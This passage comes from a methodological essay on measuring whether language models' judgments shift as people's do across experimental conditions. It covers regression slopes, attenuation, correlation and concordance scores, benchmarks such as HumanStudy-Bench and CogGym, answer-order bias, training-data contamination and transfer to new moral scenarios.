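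Its one advantage is that contrasts in different units don't have to be standardised first. The median shares this advantage and is less affected by outliers, but with few contrasts it can leave out too much. For example, Mixtral's median of −0.03 doesn't reflect the model's only strong reaction.

Summing also makes the denominator more certain. The summed human change of 4.2 is between 4.7 and 6.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.7 for the weakest single contrast. The exact figure depends on the correlation between each person's ratings of following and breaking the rule, which can't be calculated from the published means. The more negative that correlation, the larger the standard error of the sum. A bootstrap accounts for the correlation if it resamples people and keeps each person's ratings together.

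### Noise in the human changes lowers the slope

Every human change is an estimate with some error, and the slope's denominator squares it. Squaring turns positive and negative errors alike into positive amounts, so ΣD_H² is too large on average, by the sum of the squared standard errors, ΣV_H. The numerator has no such bias, because the errors in the human data are independent of the model's answers. The estimated slope is therefore, on average, roughly the true slope multiplied by

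Σδ² / (Σδ² + ΣV_H),

where δ is the true human change. Statisticians call this attenuation.

In the data from Wu and colleagues, ΣD_H² is 5.06 and ΣV_H is 0.41, so the true sum of squares is probably about 4.65. A model that matched people perfectly would therefore get a slope of around 0.92 instead of 1. Subtracting ΣV_H from the denominator corrects for this and raises GPT-4's slope from 0.58 to 0.63 and Mixtral's from 0.21 to 0.22.

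The bias is far worse when researchers estimate the human change separately for many scenarios with few people in each. If the true changes are about as large as their standard errors, as may be the case in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, a model that matches people perfectly gets a slope of 0.5. The correction is then unreliable too, because it subtracts one uncertain number from another of similar size. The ratio of sums has much less of this bias if researchers fix the directions in advance, because positive and negative errors partly cancel in a sum.

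Noise in the model's changes biases the slope only when the model's change is on the horizontal axis, as it is when researchers predict human changes from a model's. The noise then flattens the line. Persson and colleagues observed a related effect when they used model answers to estimate how headlines affect click rates. Averaging more model answers, up to ten, moved their estimates towards the human effect. With about five answers, their best calibration gave an effect of −0.10 percentage points, close to the human −0.12.

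The reverse slope also has to be calculated separately, as Σ(D_M × D_H) / ΣD_M², rather than as 1 divided by the original slope. For GPT-4 it is 1.19, the multiplier that predicts people's changes from GPT-4's with the smallest squared error. Dividing 1 by GPT-4's original slope of 0.58 gives 1.73, which would make the squared error 37% larger than using GPT-4's changes unadjusted. The two multipliers agree only if the points lie exactly on a line. The less accurately a model reflects which factors matter more to people, the smaller the best multiplier is.

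### Scores that do not use the ratio

Many papers summarise agreement without using a ratio of changes. Applying their scores to extreme cases is a useful way to compare them. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated participant whose effects are all ten times too large. The table adds such a model to the four contrasts, along with one whose answers never change. The tenfold model is purely hypothetical, because a change of 16 points is impossible on a seven-point scale.

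| Score | GPT-4 | Mixtral | Never reacts | Ten times the human change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope through the origin | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0 | 10 |
| Sign agreement | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Correlation of changes | 0.93 | 0.32 | undefined | 1 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 0.55 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 9.45 |
| Bounded error score | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.20 |

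Sign agreement is the share of contrasts in which the model moved the same way as people. It is easy to explain and always falls between 0 and 1, but it gives a perfect score to the model that moved ten times as far as people, and would give one to a model that moved a hundredth as far. It also penalizes a tiny change in the wrong direction as much as a large one. Mixtral loses two of its four points for triage changes smaller than one standard error, which another 50 runs might well have reversed.

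The correlation of changes measures whether the model moves most where people move most. It ignores their overall size, so the tenfold model scores a perfect 1. It also depends on the direction of subtraction, because it compares each change with the average change, and reversing a subtraction shifts that average. The values in the table come from subtracting low stakes from high stakes throughout. If the researcher reverses the two "follow" contrasts so that all the human changes are positive, GPT-4's correlation drops from 0.93 to 0.50 and Mixtral's from 0.32 to −0.27, even though the underlying data are the same.

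A version that measures changes from zero instead of from their average avoids this:

c = Σ(D_M × D_H) / √(ΣD_M² × ΣD_H²).

It gives 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.29 for Mixtral regardless of the direction in which each contrast is defined. A regression line with its own intercept, like the ordinary correlation, depends on that direction. Reversing the "follow" contrasts would change Mixtral's slope from 0.21 to −0.50, which is a good reason to force the line through the origin.

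*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh et al., 2024) uses correlation to compare what people and models value in a text. It scores each feature, such as length, by taking the number of pairs of texts in which the preferred one had more of that feature, subtracting the number in which it had less, and dividing by the number of pairs counted. When people judged summaries, matching the intent of the original text scored highest, at 0.596. When GPT-4o wrote summaries meant to deserve different grades, length scored 0.978. Across features, the correlation between the best model's scores and people's was 0.289 for writing texts and 0.822 for judging them.

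Oh and colleagues wanted to know whether people and models rank the features alike, which a correlation can measure. But when length ranks first for a model, the correlation can't show whether length affects the model slightly more than it affects people or several times as much.

### Error scores and the model that never reacts

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's change and the human one. It does penalise the tenfold model, whose error is nine times the average human change of 1.05 points. But it penalises under-reaction much less than exaggeration. A model that moved a tenth as far as people would have an error of only 0.95 points, one tenth of the tenfold model's error. A model can therefore get a good score by hardly reacting, especially if people's changes are small.

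The natural baseline is the error of a model whose responses never change, which equals the average size of the human change. GPT-4's error of 0.55 is about half the baseline. Mixtral's error of 1.08 is slightly larger than the baseline, even though its slope and mean ratio are positive.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, compares language models' forecasts with the results of real studies. The models forecast each study's results from its registered plan, and the results became public only after the models' training data ended. Vivalt collected forecasts for 889 effects from 39 papers. The best model's median absolute error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts were substantially better than always predicting zero or the average effect found in other papers.

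The choice of average also matters for errors. Vivalt's mean absolute error is 0.093, and the root mean squared error is 0.148 (the square root of 0.0218), nearly three times the median. A few large misses must account for much of the difference, so a reader who sees only the median would overestimate how reliable the forecasts are.

Some benchmarks convert errors into a score between 0 and 1. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, use

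score = 1 − |a − h| / B,

where a is the model's result, h is the human result and B is the range of the measure. They replace negative scores with 0 and then average over all the results. B is 1 for a proportion and 2 for a difference between two proportions, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. By the same rule, B is 12 for a change on a seven-point scale.

A bounded score still works when human changes are near zero, and it limits how much one absurd answer can affect the average. However, real changes cover only a small part of the possible range, so almost every model gets a high score. In the table, GPT-4 gets 0.95, and a model that never reacts gets 0.91. If people's choices change by 5 percentage points in every contrast, a model that never reacts scores 0.98, and one that exaggerates the changes tenfold still scores 0.78. Setting B to the typical size of a human change would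 spread the scores out, but they would then depend largely on the choice of B.

Deng and colleagues average results for single conditions (levels), such as the share who cooperate, with results for differences between conditions. A model can do well on this average by matching the levels alone. In Li and Ji's main data set, the language models' errors on levels were 24.3 to 26.1 percentage points, close to the comparison models' 23.0 and 23.7, but the two groups were not similarly close on treatment effects. A benchmark that includes both kinds of result needs to report a separate score for differences between conditions.

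### Lin's concordance coefficient

The statistician Lawrence Lin, not the Lin cited in earlier sections, proposed a coefficient in 1989 that combines correlation with a penalty for the wrong scale. For changes, it is

CCC = 2 × cov(D_M, D_H) / (s_M² + s_H² + (m_M − m_H)²),

where cov is the covariance, s² is the variance of the changes across contrasts and m is their average. It also equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by a correction factor:

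C_b = 2 × s_M × s_H / (s_M² + s_H² + (m_M − m_H)²).

The factor is 1 only if the model's changes have the same average and spread as people's. The coefficient therefore reaches 1 only when every change matches exactly.

The tenfold model has a correlation of 1 and a correction factor of 0.20, so its coefficient is 0.20. A model that moves a tenth as far as people also gets 0.20, and one that moves twice or half as far gets 0.80. Unlike error scores, the coefficient therefore doesn't favor models that under-react, but it also doesn't show whether a model's reactions are too strong or too weak. Mixtral, which missed most of the human changes, gets 0.27, close to the score of a model that ranked them all perfectly. Readers need the correlation and the correction factor separately to tell such models apart.

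Lin's coefficient shares the ordinary correlation's dependence on the direction of subtraction. With all the human changes made positive, the coefficient falls from 0.78 to 0.33 for GPT-4, from 0.27 to −0.13 for Mixtral and from 0.20 to 0.03 for the tenfold model. Replacing the averages with zero gives a version without this problem:

2 × Σ(D_M × D_H) / (ΣD_M² + ΣD_H²).

For these data it gives the same values as the table, because the human changes there average exactly zero.

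### One change per factor from many stories

So far, each contrast has come from one story. When many stories share the same factors, the researcher must first calculate one change per factor. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, which comes from survey experiments that vary several features at once. It is the change in the outcome when one factor switches from one value to another, averaged over the values of all the other factors.

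Suppose 70% of people find an action permissible when the harm is an unavoidable side effect, and 40% when it is an avoidable one. When the harm is the means to the good outcome, the shares are 50% if it is unavoidable and 40% if it is avoidable. Avoidability then lowers the share by 30 percentage points for side effects and by 10 for means. The average marginal component effect is −20 points if both cases count equally, and −28 points if 90% of the stories are about side effects. The effects for people and a model are therefore comparable only if both read the same mix of stories, and even then the average does not show how the factors interact.

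Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, applied this measure to 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Of these, 144 ask whether someone or something caused an outcome, and 62 ask whether an action was morally permissible. In one of the causal stories, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. It took both children's weight to break the horse, but people tend to say that Billy caused the damage because he broke a rule. Experts marked which factors each story contains, and 25 people answered yes or no to each question.

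Nie and colleagues also calculated an agreement score. They sorted human and model answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", where ambiguous meant that the share of people answering yes, or the probability the model gave to yes, was between 40% and 60%. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. One revision of GPT-3.5 raised agreement on the causal stories from 37.8% to 41.3% but lowered it on the moral stories from 32.3% to 20.2%. The effects of single factors are more informative than these scores, which don't explain why models and people disagree. From those effects, Nie and colleagues concluded that models weigh the factors quite differently from people, and that even models from the same company differ.

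The models are far out of date, but the design is still a good template. A researcher can treat each factor's effect in people as D_H and its effect in a model as D_M, then calculate a slope over the factors. Because the stories come from different papers, those that share one factor may also be similar in other ways, which would influence the factor's estimated effect. The number of stories also limits precision. If the share of people who answer yes has a standard deviation of 25 points across stories, the estimated effect of a factor that divides the 62 moral stories evenly has a standard error of about 6 points.

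### GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments

The difference between ranking effects and measuring their size is clearest in an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to the experimental materials. Each predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions. The predictions correlated with 476 measured effects at r = 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. For unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

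*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predictions again correlate strongly with the actual effects but systematically overestimate their size. The economist Bickley, in a commentary on the paper, estimates that they are too large by a factor of about two. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

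Shao and colleagues reanalysed the published predictions for the archive's 156 main comparisons, where the correlation is 0.81. They measured skill, which is the share by which a model reduces the squared error of predicting no effect:

skill = 1 − Σ(D_M − D_H)² / ΣD_H².

Skill is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that never reacts. GPT-4's skill was only 0.10, so despite a correlation above 0.8, its predicted sizes were barely better than predicting no effect every time. When Shao and colleagues multiplied the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from all the other studies, skill rose to 0.66, and the number of comparisons that passed their equivalence test at 0.20 standard deviations rose from 58 to 76.

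The two skill values give an estimate of the multiplier. Let k be the typical size of the model's changes relative to people's, √(ΣD_M² / ΣD_H²), and let c be the correlation measured from zero. Skill is then 2ck − k², and the best multiplier, c/k, raises it to c². Setting c² to 0.66 and the original skill to 0.10 gives c = 0.81 and k = 1.56, so the multiplier is about 0.52. The estimate is approximate because the factor differed slightly from study to study, but it agrees with Bickley's factor of two.

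The same numbers imply a slope, c × k, of about 1.27. By that measure, GPT-4's predicted changes were roughly a quarter too large, yet halving them gives the best predictions. The two figures differ because the slope describes how far the predictions move, on average, for a given human effect, while the multiplier also has to allow for predictions that are wrong in other ways. A large prediction is often large partly by mistake. Noise in the human data widens the gap by lowering the slope, but it doesn't bias the multiplier. A paper that says a model exaggerates "by a factor of two" should therefore state whether it means the slope or the multiplier.

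A multiplier from one archive needn't suit another: for GPT-4's ratings in the two moral stories, the best one was 1.19.

### HumanStudy-Bench: one score for existence, one for size

Liu and colleagues use separate scores instead of combining everything into one. Their benchmark recreates 12 classic studies of thinking, strategic games and social behaviour, published between 1946 and 2007, with language models as simulated participants. One score measures whether the responses from people and from the model support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists, and another measures whether the effects are the same size.

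The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) starts from a likelihood ratio Λ, which is how much more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. Treating both possibilities as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the effect exists is

π = Λ / (1 + Λ).

The score for one statistical test is the probability that people and the model agree:

A = π_H × π_M + (1 − π_H) × (1 − π_M).

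If the human result is close to certain and the model's result gives Λ = 0.15, then π_M and the score are both 0.13. (Liu and colleagues print 0.20 for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula.) If the human evidence is evenly balanced, with π_H = 0.5, every model scores 0.5. The full version separates positive from negative effects, so a model with a strong effect in the wrong direction scores near zero. The benchmark combines the tests within each finding, then averages over findings and studies, with equal weight for each study.

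PAS improves on counting matching significance tests, because p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 give nearly the same score. It still measures the strength of evidence, which grows with the number of answers. Liu and colleagues therefore give each simulation the same sample size as the original study, so that extra runs can't make an effect significant. A simulation that exaggerated a real effect tenfold would score very well on PAS, because the exaggeration strengthens the evidence that the effect exists.

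The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) is Lin's concordance coefficient, ρ × C_b, where ρ is the correlation between human and model effect sizes. The overall score pools the effects from all findings and again gives each study equal weight. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each with four kinds of instructions, ranging from none to a detailed life story. The table shows three of the 40 combinations.

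| Model and instructions | PAS | ECS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, given a demographic profile | 0.531 | 0.143 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a participant | 0.363 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5 Nano, no added instructions | 0.359 | 0.253 |

Gemini has the highest PAS of any combination, at 0.531, and Claude has the highest ECS, at 0.265. A perfect human replication would score close to 1 on PAS and about 0.93 on ECS, because sampling noise in the original studies limits the ECS. PAS values for single tests cluster near 0 and 1, so a model that averages 0.4 reproduces some effects almost fully and misses others almost completely. Newer systems have since overtaken all ten models.

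ECS has two parts, a correction factor and a correlation. The correction factor ranged from 0.35 to 1.00, so some simulations had about the right overall scale, but the correlation never exceeded 0.31. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to predict which effects are larger than others. Researchers rely on that ordering when they use simulated participants to choose between several interventions.

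Differences between the two collections may explain why this finding seems to contradict the high correlations in the survey archive. Liu and colleagues chose strong, well-replicated effects, and the human effect sizes lie close together, whereas the 70 survey experiments include many effects near zero along with larger ones. A correlation is lower when there is less variation to predict, even if the model's errors are no larger. ECS also uses standardised effects, so if a model's answers vary unusually little or unusually much, its effects can be in the wrong order even when its raw changes are in the right one. Liu and colleagues recalculated the score separately for each type of statistical test and still got only 0.11 to 0.16, so converting between types of effect size isn't the cause. The recalculation doesn't remove the influence of how much the answers vary, though.

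For the Claude Haiku combination in the table, regressing the model's effects on the human ones gives a slope of 0.526, which Liu and colleagues describe as a dampening trend. But the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, and the correlation is only 0.313, so the model's effects must vary about 1.7 times as much as people's. The slope is low because the model's effects, though often too large, correlate only weakly with people's. GPT-4's slope in the two moral stories is similar, at 0.58, but it does reflect weaker reactions, since the correlation measured from zero is 0.83 and the model's changes are typically 0.7 times the size of people's.

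## What a ratio near one shows

When the symptoms in the triage story became more severe, GPT-4's rating of breaking the queue rose about as far as people's (R = 1.17). It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 weighs severity much as people do and would judge other medical dilemmas as they would. That inference has four steps:

1. The factor moves people because of some consideration, such as the harm that waiting does to a very sick patient.
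2. The model moves by the same amount.
3. The best explanation of the equal movement is that the model is sensitive to the same consideration.
4. The model therefore tracks human judgment, and will do so in new cases.

GPT-4's other answers count against the conclusion. Its ratings of whether to follow the queue changed less than people's did, and its answer about whom the doctor should treat first didn't change at all. Many experiments ask only one question, so their data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

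### Why people moved

A change in people's ratings can have several causes. In the triage story, ratings could rise because people think harder when more is at stake, which is the theory behind the story. They could also rise by the same amount because very sick patients have more to lose by waiting, which is a reason to let them skip the queue no matter how hard people think.

A ratio near one doesn't establish that a model responds to the same considerations as people in the same proportions. A model that did so would match people's changes whatever the considerations were, but a model can also match the total change while weighing the considerations differently. Suppose that people rate an employee who reports a fraud 1.5 points higher because she did her duty, and 0.5 points lower because they suspect spite. A model adds 1.0 for duty and ignores spite. Both ratings rise by 1.0, so R is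 1. In a new story that rules out spite, people's ratings rise by 1.5 and the model's still by 1.0, so R drops to 0.67.

People in other countries may also react differently. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had GPT-4.1 predict average answers to 36 survey questions about family values in 32 countries. Its mean squared error was 0.25 to 0.31 in the five countries it predicted best (including the United States and Italy) and 0.59 to 0.84 in the five it predicted worst (including Denmark and Japan). These are errors in predicting average answers, not changes in answers, but they occurred even though the prompt named the country.

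Average judgments tend to repeat among similar people. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning into a common format for both people and models, and reran 15 of them with 521 new online participants. The squared correlation between the new and original human averages was 0.84, compared with 0.62 between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the original participants. The human pattern is therefore usually more than an accident of one sample, though these reruns don't show whether people who never take online surveys would respond the same way.

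### Wording and answer order

The estimate of GPT-4's change is too uncertain to pass an equivalence test with a useful margin. Even a precise match with people may partly result from the form of the question. In a yes/no question, one verdict comes with the word "yes" and that word's position on the page, so a model biased toward any one of the three can appear to be judging the story.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences with 1.35 million queries about 20 moral dilemmas. The queries went to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Huang asked the models either whether they approved of an action or whether they opposed it, and listed either "yes" or "no" first. A consistent model would answer yes to one question and no to the other. Testing every combination of question and answer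 order separated bias towards a word from bias towards its position. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B revealed a further bias towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91, towards "no". The word contributed −0.70 and the position −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased, at −0.08, but its pull towards affirming was +0.42, the largest in the study. A researcher who only reversed the question would have missed this pull and judged Luna to be nearly unbiased.

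The natural reply is that a comparison between conditions removes any constant bias. That holds for a constant shift in ratings, but the biases Huang measured are not constant. They are largest when the model is nearly undecided and vanish when it is sure, so a factor that makes the model surer also changes the bias. Huang describes the probability that the model endorses an action as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

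where θ is the model's stance, m is the pull of the answer form and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. The sign of m depends on which answer endorses the action. In this invented example, a factor raises θ from 0 to 0.6, s is 0.3, and the model has a pull of 0.3 towards "no". The share of people who endorse the action rises by 0.46.

| Question | Before | After | Model's change | R |
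|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" (yes endorses) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| "Do you oppose?" (no endorses) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Either question, without any pull | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The model's reaction matches people's exactly when a researcher asks only whether it approves, but is half as strong as theirs when the researcher asks only whether it opposes. Averaging the two questions gives 0.74, which is closer to 0.83 than either result alone.

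Other ways of asking are less affected by this problem. Huang also collected ratings on numerical scales, and answers to equivalent versions of those questions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on the same −1 to +1 scale, so experiments that use ratings, such as the triage story, are less affected than yes/no surveys. Another option is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the statement. Two classifier models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the stances they assigned had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings.

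More reasoning is a less dependable remedy. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70, but in Sonnet 4.6 it nearly eliminated the effect of position while the effect of the word remained. Huang kept the stories fixed and did not compare the models with people, so the study doesn't show how often answer form produces a ratio near one. To find out, researchers would have to ask every version of the question in both conditions of an experiment.

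### Memory of the published experiment

A model can also match people because its training data included the experiment. All three models tested on the triage story predate its publication, but a newer one could have been trained on both the story and the table of results. Its ratio would then be close to 1 for a reason that doesn't apply to unpublished stories.

Wu, Wang and colleagues checked for this by showing models the materials of 175 experiments without titles or authors and asking which study each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. A model's answers tended to fit the human data better when its guess was closer to the real title, but the correlations were weak (0.10 to 0.12) and not significant.

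This is only partly reassuring. The reported p-value for Gemini 3.1 Pro implies a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly −0.05 to 0.26, so a modest effect of memory remains possible. A model may also have learned the typical results of a famous type of dilemma even if it cannot name any paper.

A more direct test is to ask the model for the result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a model was given a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and was asked for the effect size. If its answer fell within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d, the study counted as possibly contaminated. The same test could be used for a ratio of changes by asking the model for the human change. A correct answer may be a lucky guess, since many effects in psychology are similar in size. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a vaguer memory of the result.

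Rewording a story protects only against a model's word-for-word memory of it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which examines contamination in a popular knowledge test, distinguishes such memory from knowledge spread across many training texts. Only new material can rule out that kind of knowledge, so the best safeguard is a new story with newly collected human answers.

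### The same movement by another route

Even with no memory of the experiment, a model can make the same judgement as people while interpreting the situation differently. Wu and Dreher tested for this with a story about whistleblowing. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for services that were never provided. Dr Bauer either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper. Each participant read one version, then rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four possible motives (duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards the colleague) from 1 to 6.

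The human answers came from two samples, of 125 and 742 people, in earlier work by Brotzeller and colleagues. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models, which answered as people of various ages and genders, including students. For each sample, Wu and Dreher collected 200 answers from each model for each ending. The table shows how ratings from the smaller human sample and from DeepSeek-V3 changed from silence to any kind of report.

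| Rating | Human change (95% interval) | DeepSeek-V3's change | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 (0.86 to 1.60) | +1.12 | 0.91 |
| Duty | +2.55 (2.03 to 3.07) | +1.74 | 0.68 |
| Helping others | −0.01 (−0.50 to 0.48) | +1.74 | not meaningful |
| Self-interest | −0.80 (−1.22 to −0.38) | −1.06 | 1.33 |
| Hostility | +0.66 (0.28 to 1.05) | −0.20 | −0.30 |

DeepSeek-V3 appears to match people closely on moral character, but not on helpfulness or hostility. Reporting the fraud greatly raised the model's rating of Dr Bauer's keenness to help others, but did not raise people's. It also made people suspect more hostility, while the model's hostility rating fell slightly. All five models rated the whistleblower as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

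The match on character may be a coincidence. The other four models had ratios of 0.50, 1.80, 1.85 and 2.12, and when ratios are this scattered, it isn't surprising that one of five is near 1. A researcher who picked DeepSeek-V3 for its ratio could easily find a worse match in the next experiment.

Wu and Dreher also found that people who attributed more hostility to Dr Bauer gave lower character ratings, and that this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models than in people.

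Wu and Dreher's study shows that models and people can differ greatly on why someone acted even when the ratio for character is 0.91. It doesn't prove that the models reached their character judgments in a different way from people. Motive ratings are answers to further questions and don't record how anyone reached the character judgment. People may well decide what they think of Dr Bauer first and fill in the motives afterwards. Wu and Dreher accept that their data cannot establish a causal path. They also used a single story, did not preregister the analysis, and note that many model ratings were at the top of the scale.

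An experiment could test the route by changing the motive itself. In half the stories, Dr Bauer and the colleague could be rivals for a promotion. If suspected hostility affects people's judgments but not DeepSeek-V3's, the rivalry should lower people's ratings of Dr Bauer's character more than it lowers the model's, and the ratio for that factor would be well below 1.

### Transfer to new cases

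How closely a model matches people can vary greatly between related experiments. Among the 50 models in CogGym, the best squared correlation with human averages on text experiments was 0.59, against a human reference value of 0.93. Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted some experiments almost perfectly and others hardly better than chance, even within one topic, and fit varied widely between experiments from the same paper. The models that agreed with people on Sauter and Schirmer's original dilemmas did not always react as people did to the altered versions.

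A match between models and people can also fail when the audience changes. Brotzeller and colleagues' larger sample, who heard about the fraud some time after it happened, rated duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller sample did. When Wu and Dreher gave the models both wordings and matching personas, the models' ratings of duty differed by at most 0.07 points. The models did not reproduce the human difference, though its cause is unknown because the two human samples also differed in age and recruitment.

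Dillion and colleagues offer the best evidence for transfer. They rewrote 72 published moral scenarios, changing features such as the harm done or the person's intention, then collected ratings from 727 Americans and four models. The correlation between human and model averages was 0.97 to 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones. On a scale from −4 to +4, the models' average error was only 0.08 points larger for the new scenarios (interval −0.04 to 0.20), a result that reciting old results could not produce.

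But these results again concern levels. The most accurate model, Qwen-3-32B, had a mean squared error of 0.53 on the old scenarios and 0.61 on the new ones. If its errors on the two versions of a scenario are unrelated, its typical error in the change between them is √(0.53 + 0.61), or about 1.1 points. If the human change is 2 points, that error would move a ratio of 1 to about 0.5 or 1.5.

Dillion and colleagues also dispute the conclusion of Schröder and colleagues, whose reworded scenarios changed people's responses far more than models'. Dillion and colleagues argue that many of those scenarios were confusing, such as the one about closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". Models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. After adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario and how much they disagreed about it, the difference fell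 to 0.44 points and was no longer significant. The interval for the adjusted difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so it doesn't exclude the original gap. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about some scenarios simply because the cases are hard.

At least one of the failures involves no obvious confusion. In the original scenario, someone always pays off debts before buying things for themselves; in the new one, they always pay off debts before buying food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 3.70 to 3.81. This model is old, and newer ones may do better, but a test of transfer should look for failures like this one.

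*This human study did not involve human subjects* sets out two requirements for replacing people with a model in a new case: the new scenarios must not have influenced the model's training, and its average error must be the same in both conditions. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal errors. The review cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate still produced estimates about 30% off, with 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher who already knew that the errors were equal would know the human change and not need the model.

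A researcher can support a claim about stories that have no human data by listing all the stories the claim should cover, drawing some at random, and collecting human answers to those. Because the draw is random, the results apply to the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the stories. They don't apply to kinds of stories that the list leaves out.

The same human answers can correct the model's estimate. Suppose the model's average change over 200 stories is 0.90. On a random 40 of them, the model averages 0.95 and people average 0.75. The model overshoots by 0.20 on those 40, so the corrected estimate for all 200 is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The review describes this form of calibration, which adds a correction instead of rescaling the model's change. Averaged over such random draws, the correction removes the model's bias whatever its ratio.

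The model helps more when its answers change more in the stories where people's answers change more. If its changes correlate with people's at 0.6 across stories, the best weighting lowers the variance of the estimate by at most 36%, about the same as having human data on 62 stories instead of 40. A model whose changes are always half the size of people's is therefore more useful than one whose ratios average 1 but vary unpredictably. Schröder and colleagues want researchers to validate models against people in every new application. With calibration, the human answers needed for this check also improve the estimate, which makes the check less of a burden.

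### Whether people's change is the right target

All of this assumes that a model's responses should change as much as people's do. That is right when the aim is to predict people. A researcher who pilots a survey with simulated participants wants them to make the same mistakes as people, including any tendency to favour the first option on the list.

Under the theory behind the triage story, a model that gives advice could have a ratio of 0 and be a better judge than people. If people's ratings change with the stakes only because they think less carefully when little is at stake, a model that thinks carefully every time would give the same rating in both conditions. But the same change in people's ratings could occur because sicker patients have a stronger claim, and a ratio of 0 would then mean that the model has missed something important.

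The argument for keeping people as the standard is that many moral questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no established correct answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues make this argument and consider human-likeness especially worth studying on such questions. They also tested whether models differ from people because the models are more competent. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73. Gemini resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. These results can't settle what happens on tasks where people are prone to error, because there are few experiments and the collection favours tasks people do well.

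Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead test whether models identify the moral reasons that bear on a case. They reanalysed MoReBench, a benchmark in which professional philosophers wrote scoring criteria for moral dilemmas. On a sample of 100 cases, open-ended answers from three leading models earned 68% to 72% of the available score. When the same models wrote their own criteria, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' sets of criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so an expert standard can contain errors, just as a popular one can.

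But a model can list a reason without giving it the right weight. Criteria from Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than those from one of the three leading models. A model could list the severity of a patient's symptoms every time and never let it affect a rating. Changing the severity tests whether it affects the rating, and the test doesn't always need human data. If a factor is morally irrelevant, the model's ratings shouldn't change, however much people's do. If it is relevant, reasons usually determine the direction of the change, but rarely whether it should be 0.5 points or 1.5. The change in people's ratings gives a size to compare against, but it may not be the right one.

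The two standards may also pull model training in different directions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 models before and after the training that makes them helpful and acceptable to users. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining, and the versions without this training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The trained versions usually predicted better in one-shot games and choices between lotteries, where behaviour is closer to what theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training shifts predictions away from what people do and towards behaviour they endorse. They studied choices in games, so the same may not hold for moral ratings.

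In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) studied emotion, a factor whose relevance to moral judgment is debatable. They took short descriptions of contested behaviour from an online forum and added an emotion, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated neutral, positive and negative versions of 4,678 situations on a scale from 1 to 7. Four people rated all three versions of 100 of these situations. The table shows the average changes from the neutral version.

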